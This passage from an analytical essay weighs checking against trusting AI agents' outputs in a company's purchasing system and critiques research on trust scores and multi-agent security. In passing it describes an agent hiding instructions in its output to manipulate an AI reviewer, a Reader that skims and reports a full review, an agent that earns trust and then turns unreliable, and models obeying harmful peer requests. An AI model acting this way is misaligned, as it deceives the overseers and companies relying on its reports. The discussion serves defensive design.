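If checks wrongly flag 5% of correct prices and each false alarm costs €100, checking saves the company money only when fewer than about 97.5% of prices are correct. The false alarms cost about as much as the checks, so the error rate at which checking starts to save money roughly doubles.

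The rule compares checking an output with using it unchecked, but does not determine whether the output is worth using at all. If the check caught only 20% of errors, then, ignoring false alarms, it would no longer be worthwhile once the Reader's accuracy exceeded 95%. That would justify skipping this check, but not trusting the Reader more. If a wrong price costs more than a right one could gain, it may be best for the company to discard the Reader's output and ask a person.

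Since p can differ from one output to the next, the company can also choose which outputs to check. Suppose one contract in ten has tiered prices, and the Reader gets 90% of those right and 99.6% of the others. Ignoring false alarms, checking every contract saves the company an average of €0.44 per order after the cost of the checks, while checking only the tiered contracts saves €3.50. The company does better by leaving the simple contracts unchecked because it has good reason to expect the Reader to get them right.

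Unlike the regress argument, the cost argument gives the company a reason to accept one of its own agents' work without checking it, based on what the company knows about that agent. But that reason is weaker when checks are cheaper or errors cost much more. If a program could make the same check for one cent, checking would pay for itself until p reached 99.9975%. If an error cost €1 million, a €100 check that caught 80% of errors would pay for itself until p reached 99.9875%. The argument proves that complete checking is often a poor use of money, not that it is impossible.

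### Why some checking has to continue

The rule assumes p is known, but the company can estimate p only from outputs it has checked, and that estimate can become outdated if the Reader changes. A check that isn't worth doing just to catch errors may still be worth doing to keep the estimate current.

Suppose the Reader is right 99.5% of the time. A €5 check then averts an average loss of €2, so each check costs the company €3 on balance. Now suppose that for each order there is one chance in 10,000 that the vendor silently replaces the model with one that is right only 80% of the time. After such a change, the average order costs the company another €97.50 in wrong prices. If the company checks a random share q of orders, the chance that an order reveals an error is q × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16q, so the company places on average 1/(0.16q) orders before it finds one. If it then investigates and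 discovers the change, the average cost per order is about

€3q + 0.0001 × €97.50 / (0.16q)

The cost per order is lowest, at about €0.86, when q is about 14%. Checking every order would cost about €3.06. Checking none would save money until the model changed, and would then lose €97.50 on every order until someone noticed.

The calculation leaves out some costs, including unnecessary investigations. The original Reader also makes mistakes, and at this rate of checking, one of them would start such an investigation about every 1,800 orders. The best share of orders to check also depends on how often vendors replace models, which most buyers can only guess. But under most reasonable assumptions, that share is well above zero and well below one.

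### Outputs that nobody can check in time

Verifying an output requires a standard to test it against, such as a contract, a specification or a result. Some outputs have no such standard when people have to act on them, so people would have to act without verification even if checking took no time or money.

Forecasts are the clearest case of outputs that can't be verified before someone has to act on them. Suppose the Researcher predicts that seal prices will rise by a fifth within a year. If the prediction is right, the company should consider ordering 60,000 seals now, an order large enough to qualify for Northgate's lower price. The company won't know whether the prediction was right until next year, but it has to place its order this month.

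Research can pose the same problem. William Bugg, a physicist on the 99-author experiment, told Hardwig that he expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years, and the paper to be of no general interest within five. By the time one person working alone had repeated the experiment, its result would have been obsolete. More open-ended research may have no agreed standard for judging results, even later. If the company asks an agent for the most promising way to make seals last longer, nobody has a list of correct answers, and a failed attempt wouldn't show that another approach would have done better.

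Later results are still useful because they show how good the forecaster is. If the Researcher gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen, and any number from 61 to 79 would be unsurprising. If only 45 happen, the company should stop relying on those forecasts. This record doesn't verify the Researcher's next forecast, but it gives the company a reason to trust or distrust it.

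Splitting such tasks into parts that someone can check can make the results more reliable, but some parts may be impossible to check in advance. The forecast about seals may use five figures for rubber prices and past orders, together with a judgement that last year's pattern will continue. A checker can confirm the five figures today, but not the judgement. Suppose each figure is right 95% of the time, the judgement is right 80% of the time, all six are independent, and the forecast is good only if all six are right. The forecast is then good about 62% of the time. Perfect checks on the figures would raise this to 80%, but no further checking of the figures could raise it more, because the judgement would still be wrong 20% of the time.

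Hardwig's account of shared knowledge helps explain why splitting up a task rarely removes the problem. In his schematic example, one person knows one premise, another knows a second, and someone else has to know that the conclusion follows from them. Lean can check that last step in a proof, but in a forecast the step includes an assumption about the future, and in open-ended research it often includes a judgement that nothing important is missing.

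Splitting a task therefore reduces how much a user has to accept unverified. For some tasks it may leave nothing, and the argument then doesn't apply. When a judgement does remain, the company still doesn't have to trust it. It could ignore the forecast, or order 10,000 seals now and the rest later so that a mistake would cost less. The argument proves only that a company can't both verify such an output and use it in time.

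### Random inspection

If checking everything costs too much, the company might check a few outputs at random and penalise anyone it catches cheating. The threat could then keep the other outputs honest. Suppose the Reader's operator can save an amount g on a contract by having the Reader skim it and report a full review. The company inspects a share q of outputs, an inspection detects skimming with probability d, and an operator that the company catches loses the saving and pays a penalty F. Skimming then brings the operator an expected

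g − q · d · (g + F)

so it doesn't pay if

q · d · (g + F) ≥ g

If skimming saves €10, the penalty is €90 and d is 0.8, then q must be at least 10 / (0.8 × 100), or 12.5%. The company has to inspect one output in eight. At €5 per inspection, this costs about 63 cents per output, compared with €5 if it inspected every output.

With a larger penalty, the company could inspect even fewer outputs. If the penalty were €990, inspecting one output in 80 would be enough. But the company can't collect more than the operator has to lose, and an operator that can return under a new name may have little to lose. Deterrence also depends on how often inspections detect skimming. If an inspection caught only one case in ten, the company would have to inspect every output for a €90 penalty to deter skimming, and if inspections caught any less, that penalty wouldn't deter it at all. According to Kappel, Hardwig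 had similar reasons for doubting that deterrence keeps scientists honest. Others may detect misconduct too rarely, and researchers may deal with one another too few times for a bad reputation to matter.

The threat also has to remain believable. Once the threat deters skimming, inspectors find none, and each inspection looks like a waste of €5. If the company stops inspecting and the operator finds out, skimming becomes profitable again. The company therefore has to commit to an inspection rate and keep to it even when inspectors find nothing.

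Random inspection doesn't remove trust, because the company still accepts seven in eight outputs unchecked. It does so because it expects the operator to respond to the penalty. That is an expectation about the source, though it doesn't require believing that the operator has goodwill. Onora O'Neill's Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* suggests that audit can support trustworthiness, and so indirectly help people to place their trust well or refuse it.

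Penalties don't deter honest mistakes in the same way. A Reader that takes the wrong row from Northgate's schedule hasn't chosen to save anything, and it can't avoid an error it hasn't detected. With one inspection in eight and d at 0.8, the company catches a tenth of such mistakes. If the Reader gets 5% of prices wrong, 4.5% of prices are still wrong after inspection.

A penalty for mistakes might still give the operator a reason to buy a better model. Suppose one costs an extra €1 per contract and cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%. With a €90 penalty, the better model saves the operator only 36 cents per contract in expected penalties (0.04 × 0.1 × €90), so it isn't worth buying. With a €990 penalty, it saves €3.96 and the operator should buy it. But an honest operator would then pay an average of 99 cents per contract for the remaining mistakes, and would have to charge the company more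 or take its Reader elsewhere.

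## Building trust in or relying on external checks

A company that can't check everything has to decide which outputs its agents may use unchecked. It could build trust into the system by keeping an estimate of each agent's reliability and using it to decide what the agent may do and how often to check its work. Or it could ignore what the agents expect of one another and accept an output only if it passes an external check. People who argue over the two approaches often mean different things by "designing for trust."

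### Three meanings of designing for trust

Designing for trust can mean making the agents trustworthy. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines this as safe, fair and predictable behaviour. A company that buys a better Reader is designing for trust in this sense. Hardly anyone objects to that, but it doesn't determine how the Payer should treat the Reader's next price.

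It can also mean that the system stores a number or label for how much the Payer trusts the Reader, and other rules depend on that value.

Finally, it can mean judging the whole system by whether its agents' reliance on each other's outputs is justified. At each handoff, the agent that accepts an output, or the developer who arranged for it to do so, should have good enough reasons to rely on that output, given the harm a mistake would cause.

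A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. If the company buys an excellent Reader without testing it, the Reader is trustworthy but nobody has grounds for relying on it. A trust score compiled from fake ratings is an explicit variable, but it gives no grounds for relying on the agent it rates. A company can safely use a poor Reader if a good check tests every price.

Supporters of external checks can accept warranted reliance as a goal, since a check is one way to justify relying on an output. They disagree with those who want to build trust into the system mainly about whether the system should represent trust as an explicit variable.

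### The case for building trust in

Every system of agents leaves some handoffs unchecked, often without anyone having chosen to. The Payer accepted tiered prices without seeing the schedule because a developer had connected one agent to the next, not because anyone at the company decided it should. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, describes this with a term from the study of organisations. People who accept an authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without scrutiny. A language model's zone covers nearly everything its safety training doesn't forbid, so a slightly wrong instruction can pass down a long chain of agents without any of them questioning it. Since some handoffs will go unchecked, it seems better to choose them deliberately, using evidence about the agents.

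One objection to this argument is that it confuses trust with default acceptance. If the Payer had no expectation about the Reader, its behaviour shows that the system lacked a check, not that systems need trust. That describes the Payer fairly, but making handoffs deliberate also means removing default acceptance. The objection is stronger against the idea that the company needs a trust score. The company could list its handoffs and record why an unchecked output is acceptable at each one, adding a check or a limit wherever it can't find a reason. Its reliance would then be warranted without any agent having to score its trust in another.

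Constant checking can also stop work. In Chen's escape game, inaction caused almost all the deaths of the model that checked most. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes per contract, and so checks 48 in an eight-hour day, while the Reader produces 60. The queue grows by 12 a day, and after 20 working days it holds 240 contracts, a full week's work. A hurried reviewer may then begin to approve contracts unread. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval eventually grant them by habit, so a compulsory check becomes default acceptance again. The delay comes from slow checks, whether or not they are external, and the company could reduce it by hiring a second reviewer or using a program that compares a price with a schedule in under a second.

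A trust estimate can also show where checks are most useful, such as on contracts with tiered prices. Supporters of external checks can accept this use of trust estimates because the estimates come from checks.

They have more reason to resist letting the estimate set permissions. The company might use a new Reader's prices only for payments of up to €1,000, then raise the limit as the Reader's record grows. This reduces the possible damage while the company knows little about the Reader. But an operator planning a single large fraud can wait for the higher limit. The bank's €60,000 limit stays the same however good the record looks.

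### The case for external verification

A record describes past outputs, but the company loses money if the next one is wrong. Suppose a Reader has 78 clean checked outputs, so its expected reliability is 98.75%. A check that catches 80% of errors lowers the chance that a price is wrong from 1.25% to about 0.25% once the price has passed. The Reader would need 398 clean outputs to reach that figure from its record alone.

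The check doesn't guarantee the next output either, since it misses one error in five. The 80% is also an estimate from the checker's own record, so relying on the check still means relying on a record. But the check adds evidence about this particular price, and the company couldn't learn from a record that Northgate's schedule is unusually confusing.

Trust scores are also open to manipulation, as the ERC-8004 registries show, but so are checks. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that hides instructions in its output to influence the language model that reviews it. This attack doesn't work on a small program that compares two numbers. The risk of manipulation is therefore a reason to prefer simple checks, since it is nearly as serious for a language model reviewer as for a trust score.

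Outsiders can also audit a check. If Harrow complains that it lost the order unfairly, the company could show an auditor the price schedule, the quantity and the rule for comparing them, and the auditor could repeat the comparison. The company couldn't answer the complaint by saying that its Payer trusted its Reader. *Trust Without Trusting* explains why a repeatable check is better than relying on someone to certify the result. A person can leave or lose a key, a blockchain can halt or split, and the owner of a running service can shut it down, but a calculation that anyone can repeat doesn't depend on any of them.

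A beta score is as easy to audit as a check on outputs if the company publishes the formula and the record, because an auditor can then recompute it. Either way, the auditor needs the inputs, and Northgate may not want outsiders to read its contract. Auditability is mainly a reason not to rely on informal trust, such as a line in the Payer's instructions that calls the Reader reliable.

### The Trust-Vulnerability Paradox

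Another objection to building in trust is that it may make agents careless. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) claim that greater trust helps agents work together but also leads them to reveal and permit more than a task requires, which they call the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox.

The test used 19 scenarios: six set in companies, seven on a deep-sea expedition and six in a colony on Mars. In each, one agent guards something sensitive, such as a door code or the authority to use a repair drone, and one or two others try to get it. In one scenario, a gold warehouse catches fire and an employee asks the manager for the code so he can help carry out the gold.

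The researchers set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. In their published prompts, the low setting amounts to a sentence telling the guarding agent that it doesn't trust the other agent at all, and the high setting to one saying that it trusts the other very much, sometimes with a brief reason. The researchers also describe a gate that becomes less strict, and a setting that permits more detail, as trust rises. If they applied these as described, they built part of the result into the experiment.

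Their over-exposure rate (OER) is the share of conversations in which the guarding agent's final output contains anything beyond the minimum the task needs. Authorisation drift (AD) measures how much that rate varies with trust:

AD = Σ w(τ) × (OER(τ) − average OER)²

Here τ is the level of trust, and the weights w(τ) sum to 1. With equal weights, AD is the ordinary variance of the three exposure rates.

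Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. One splits a secret among several guarding agents, so that a set number of them must contribute to reconstruct it. The other adds a guardian agent that reviews each reply before it goes out and can allow, shorten or refuse it, or ask for verification. The table gives the exposure rates in AgentScope, one of three software frameworks they used.

| Model and defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Drift |
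|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 0.017 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secrets | 15% | 25% | 38% | 0.009 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% | 0.013 |

All four models revealed more when their instructions expressed more trust, and both defences helped at the high-trust setting. But lower drift doesn't always mean a safer system, since an agent that revealed everything to everyone would have zero drift. Splitting secrets cut DeepSeek's drift by about 80%, partly because exposure at low trust rose from 12% to 21%. The researchers attribute this rise to extra messages that their strict measure counts as slight exposure. Averaged over the three trust levels, DeepSeek's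 exposure fell from 35% to 30% with split secrets and to 28% with the guardian, so the guardian did better overall despite its higher drift.

One of the published drift figures also looks wrong. For DeepSeek in LangGraph, another framework, Xu and colleagues report exposure rates of 26%, 46% and 47% and a drift of 0.030. Their formula gives 0.009 for those rates, so their conclusion that LangGraph is the framework most sensitive to trust doesn't follow from their averages.

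The other half of the paradox, that trust helps agents do their tasks, has even less support. Xu and colleagues write that greater trust made the agents more successful, but the success rates they quote for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its exposure rates, so the study gives no separate evidence that trust improved the work.

Some of the exposures may also have been sensible, since a manager who trusts an employee "very much" and needs help in a fire has a good reason to share the code. The 1,488 conversations include only four or five for each combination of scenario, trust level and set-up, so individual results are noisy.

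The study does show that a statement about trust, with little or no evidence behind it, can change what a model reveals. That is a reason not to write "you trust the Reader" into the Payer's instructions, although the experiment measured willingness to share secrets, not willingness to accept a price unchecked. Models may also defer to other agents without being told to trust them. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports that models obeyed harmful requests from peer agents after refusing the same requests from users. The company can avoid much of this danger by calculating a score from checked outputs and having a program outside the agents apply it.

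### Splitting tasks and granting authority by degrees

Several recent designs combine trust with external checks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is the most ambitious of them. Before delegating a task, an agent assesses how important it is, whether the result is reversible, and how hard the result will be to verify. It may delegate the task only if there is a precise way to check the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, resource-intensive or complex to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check. Tomašev and colleagues call this contract-first decomposition.

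Choosing a supplier might break down into five smaller tasks: find the row for 10,000 seals, copy its price, multiply, compare the totals, and judge whether each supplier will deliver on time. A program or a second reading can check the first four, which leaves only the judgement about delivery unchecked.

The proposal lists four ways to verify a part. The delegating agent can inspect the result, hire an outside auditor, or require a cryptographic proof. It can also have several agents judge the result and pay those that give the majority answer. This last method rewards agreement, so if most of the agents misread Northgate's schedule in the same way, they would all be paid for the wrong answer.

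Once a result passes, the delegating agent signs a statement confirming this, which becomes part of the record of the agent that did the work. Until then, an automated contract holds the payment, along with a deposit from the agent that did the work. If the delegating agent disputes the result within a set period, a panel of human experts or AI agents can decide who gets the money. Each agent is also responsible for the work of any agent it hires. If the Analyst had hired the Reader, the Analyst would have to verify the Reader's price and give the Payer signed evidence that it had done so.

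An agent's authority grows with its reputation. Agents with a low reputation work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work with little intervention. In high-stakes fields, permissions last only as long as the task, and an agent that delegates part of its task may pass on only the permissions that part requires. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system revokes its active permissions throughout the delegation chain.

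The proposal also limits how much reputation can decide. Some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data, would have checks that nobody could skip to save time or money. The €48,000 payment would need such a check however good the Reader's record was. An agent could skip the whole procedure for short, predictable tasks of little importance, because the negotiation and checks might take more effort than the task is worth.

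Tomašev and colleagues claim that contract-first decomposition makes every delegated objective "inherently verifiable", but they also acknowledge that open-ended research is hard to verify and needs either highly trusted agents or resource-intensive oversight. The second statement is more realistic, though graduated authority can limit the damage from work that nobody could verify. The design is a proposal meant to inform future protocols, and the paper reports no experiment showing that it works better than simpler arrangements.

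### Permissions that depend on a trust score

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) express graduated authority as formulas. They are concerned about an agent that cooperates until it has earned trust, then remains agreeable while its factual claims become unreliable. A system that judges the agent only by its cooperative behaviour would not detect this decline.

They therefore keep five scores for each agent. The epistemic score reflects whether its statements are reliable, and the behavioural score whether it acts as expected. The others cover its role, its accountability to other agents and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score T comes from two running totals, a for passed checks and b for failed ones:

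- after a pass, a becomes γa + 1 and b becomes γb
- after a failure, a becomes γa and b becomes γb + ω
- T = a / (a + b)

This is close to Jøsang and Ismail's beta formula with fading. The factor γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of old results, and ω makes a failure count for more than a pass. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks over a long period, and γ is below 1, its score settles around

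T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 3, a Reader that passes 98.75% of checks scores about 0.963, and one that passes 95% scores 0.864. The score therefore isn't the probability that the next price is right, and a company that requires 98.75% reliability has to set its threshold at 0.963.

The scores also depend on one another. If the score Tₖ is a prerequisite for the score Tₗ, the system lowers Tₗ to an effective score:

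effective Tₗ = Tₗ × Π [1 − Cₗₖ(1 − Tₖ)]

The product runs over all the prerequisites of Tₗ, and Cₗₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each one matters. The system then combines the effective scores, using weights αₗ that sum to 1 and a negative number p:

Φ = (Σ αₗ × (effective Tₗ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p becomes more negative, Φ gets closer to the lowest effective score. The weights shift over time towards the kind of trust whose failures have recently caused the most harm.

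Suppose we use only two of the scores, and a Reader has 0.95 for behaviour but 0.40 for epistemic reliability. If C is 0.8, its effective behavioural score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.49. With equal weights and p = −6, Φ is about 0.43. A plain average of the original scores would be about 0.68. If an action requires 0.55, the Reader would keep its permission under the plain average but lose it under Φ.

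An agent may perform an action only while Φ is above that action's threshold and each score the action specifically requires is above its own threshold. The system recalculates these values at every step, so permissions can expire quickly.

Nipu and colleagues tested the formulas in a simulation without a language model, in which an agent randomly passed about 90% of its checks. After 80 steps, its pass rate dropped to 30% for epistemic checks, while its pass rate for behavioural checks was 93%. Over 400 runs, the agent lost a high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop, whereas a rule based on behaviour alone would never have withdrawn that permission.

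That speed is probably due largely to the chosen threshold. Under the published settings, three steps would lower the epistemic score only from about 0.75 to 0.68 on average. A drop of about 10% could bring Φ below 0.55 only if Φ was about 0.61 or less before anything went wrong. An honest agent that close to the threshold could easily lose its permission by chance, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

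Nipu and colleagues also prove that their rule "breaks" the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, because good behaviour can't compensate for a collapse in epistemic reliability. The proof requires the epistemic score to fall, which happens only if the checks detect the collapse. Nipu and colleagues assume that every check is noisy but informative. Their formulas act on the results of verification, so they can't make up for poor checks. For example, the weak checker that makes a Reader's 95% accuracy look like 99% would give it a score of 0.971 here, above the 0.963 threshold, so the Reader would keep a permission meant for Readers that are right 98.75% of the time.

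### Zero trust and the six grounds for reliance

In security engineering, "zero trust" has a narrower meaning than the absence of all trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request for access. Each decision should grant the least privilege necessary, on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside the network. A program is not trusted just because it runs on the company's own computers. For AI agents, Nipu and colleagues summarise the approach as continuous verification, with identities that others can verify, narrow permissions, and the ability to revoke access at each call.

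NIST's zero trust architecture rules out accepting requests by default, but it still allows trust based on evidence about who is making them. The component that decides on a request uses what NIST calls a trust algorithm, which may calculate a score from information about the requester.

Zero trust also deals with access, not content, so the €48,000 payment to Northgate would have gone through. Organisations have used it in ordinary networks for years, but their experience doesn't show that it would catch a wrong price.

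Hu and Rong (2025), whose classification *Trust Without Trusting* cites, distinguish six grounds on which one agent might rely on another. The purchasing system could use all of them:

- Brief: a certificate from an industry body that the Reader passed a test on price schedules.
- Claim: the Reader's own statement that it reviewed both contracts in full.
- Proof: cryptographic or hardware evidence that the advertised model read the contract.
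- Stake: an €8,000 deposit that the Reader's operator loses if a price is wrong.
- Reputation: other companies' ratings of the Reader.
- Constraint: the bank's refusal to send more than €60,000.

Hu and Rong's classification makes it easier to compare designs and see what each mechanism contributes, but it doesn't measure how well any of them works. The certificate and the ratings are evidence of how well the Reader usually works, and the proof shows what it ran. The deposit compensates the company and gives the operator a reason to be careful, while the bank's limit caps the loss. The company could have all six mechanisms and still pay based on the wrong price, because in these forms none of them compares €4.80 with the row for 10,000 seals. To catch that error, it would need to add a check of the price itself, or a proof that covers the comparison as well as the model's calculations.

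### The purchasing system designed both ways

Suppose the company places 1,000 orders a year, 100 of them under contracts with tiered prices. As before, the Reader gets 90% of the tiered prices right and 99.6% of the others. Each wrong price that gets through costs €8,000. Rereading a contract costs €100 and catches 80% of errors, so it is worthwhile when more than about 1.6% of prices are wrong. In every version of the system, the bank refuses transfers above €60,000.

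In the version that builds trust, the company keeps a record of the Reader's checked prices, and the Payer skips the rereading when the record is good enough. To keep the record current, the company also rereads a random one in ten of the contracts the Payer skips. With a single record for all contracts, the Reader's overall error rate is 1.36%, so the Payer skips routine rereading and would very likely pay the wrong price for the pump seals. With a separate record for tiered prices, the Payer rereads all 100 of those contracts and has an 80% chance of finding the mistake.

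In the version with external checks, the Reader's record makes no difference. The company could have an independent reviewer reread every contract, or it could require the Reader to name the row it used and have a program read that row from the contract and compare its range and price with the order. Suppose this row check costs €2 and catches 70% of errors, missing those that come from a surcharge or an amendment elsewhere in the contract. The check would have rejected Northgate's €4.80.

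The table compares the yearly costs, ignoring false alarms. The last column shows the expected loss on contracts with a single price if the vendor silently switches to a model that is right only 80% of the time. This is the loss before a check first finds an error, assuming that the error leads the company to discover the switch.

| Design | Checks | Losses from wrong prices | Total | Loss after a silent switch |
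|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, with a single record | €10,000 | €100,096 | €110,096 | €92,000 |
| Trust, with a separate record for tiered prices | €19,000 | €42,496 | €61,496 | €92,000 |
| Rereading every contract | €100,000 | €21,760 | €121,760 | €2,000 |
| Row check on every contract | €2,000 | €32,640 | €34,640 | €3,400 |
| Row check on every contract, rereading for tiered prices | €12,000 | €13,440 | €25,440 | €3,400 |

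Trust with a single record costs slightly more than having no checks, which would lose €108,800 a year. If the company keeps a separate record for tiered prices, it spends about €60,000 a year less than by rereading everything. But it loses €90,000 more each time the vendor switches models without notice, so the saving disappears if that happens more than about twice in three years.

The row check costs less than either approach because it is cheap enough to run on every order. It also keeps the Reader's record up to date, so the company would notice a new model after about seven orders on average. Trust is still useful in the cheapest design, because the Reader's poor record on tiered prices determines which contracts also get a full rereading.

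That combination works only if rereading finds errors that the row check misses. The last row of the table assumes rereading catches 80% of them. If it caught none, the combination would cost €44,640, which is €10,000 more than the row check alone. The company would need to test both checks on the same set of known errors before paying for rereading.

These results depend on having a €2 check that catches most errors. Without one, trust with separate records would be the cheapest option in an ordinary year. No check can confirm the Researcher's forecast of seal prices in time, so an external rule can only limit how many seals the company orders based on it. The Researcher's record can help set that limit. If its past forecasts have been well calibrated, the company might order 20,000 seals now instead of 10,000, and accept the cost of storing them if prices don't rise.
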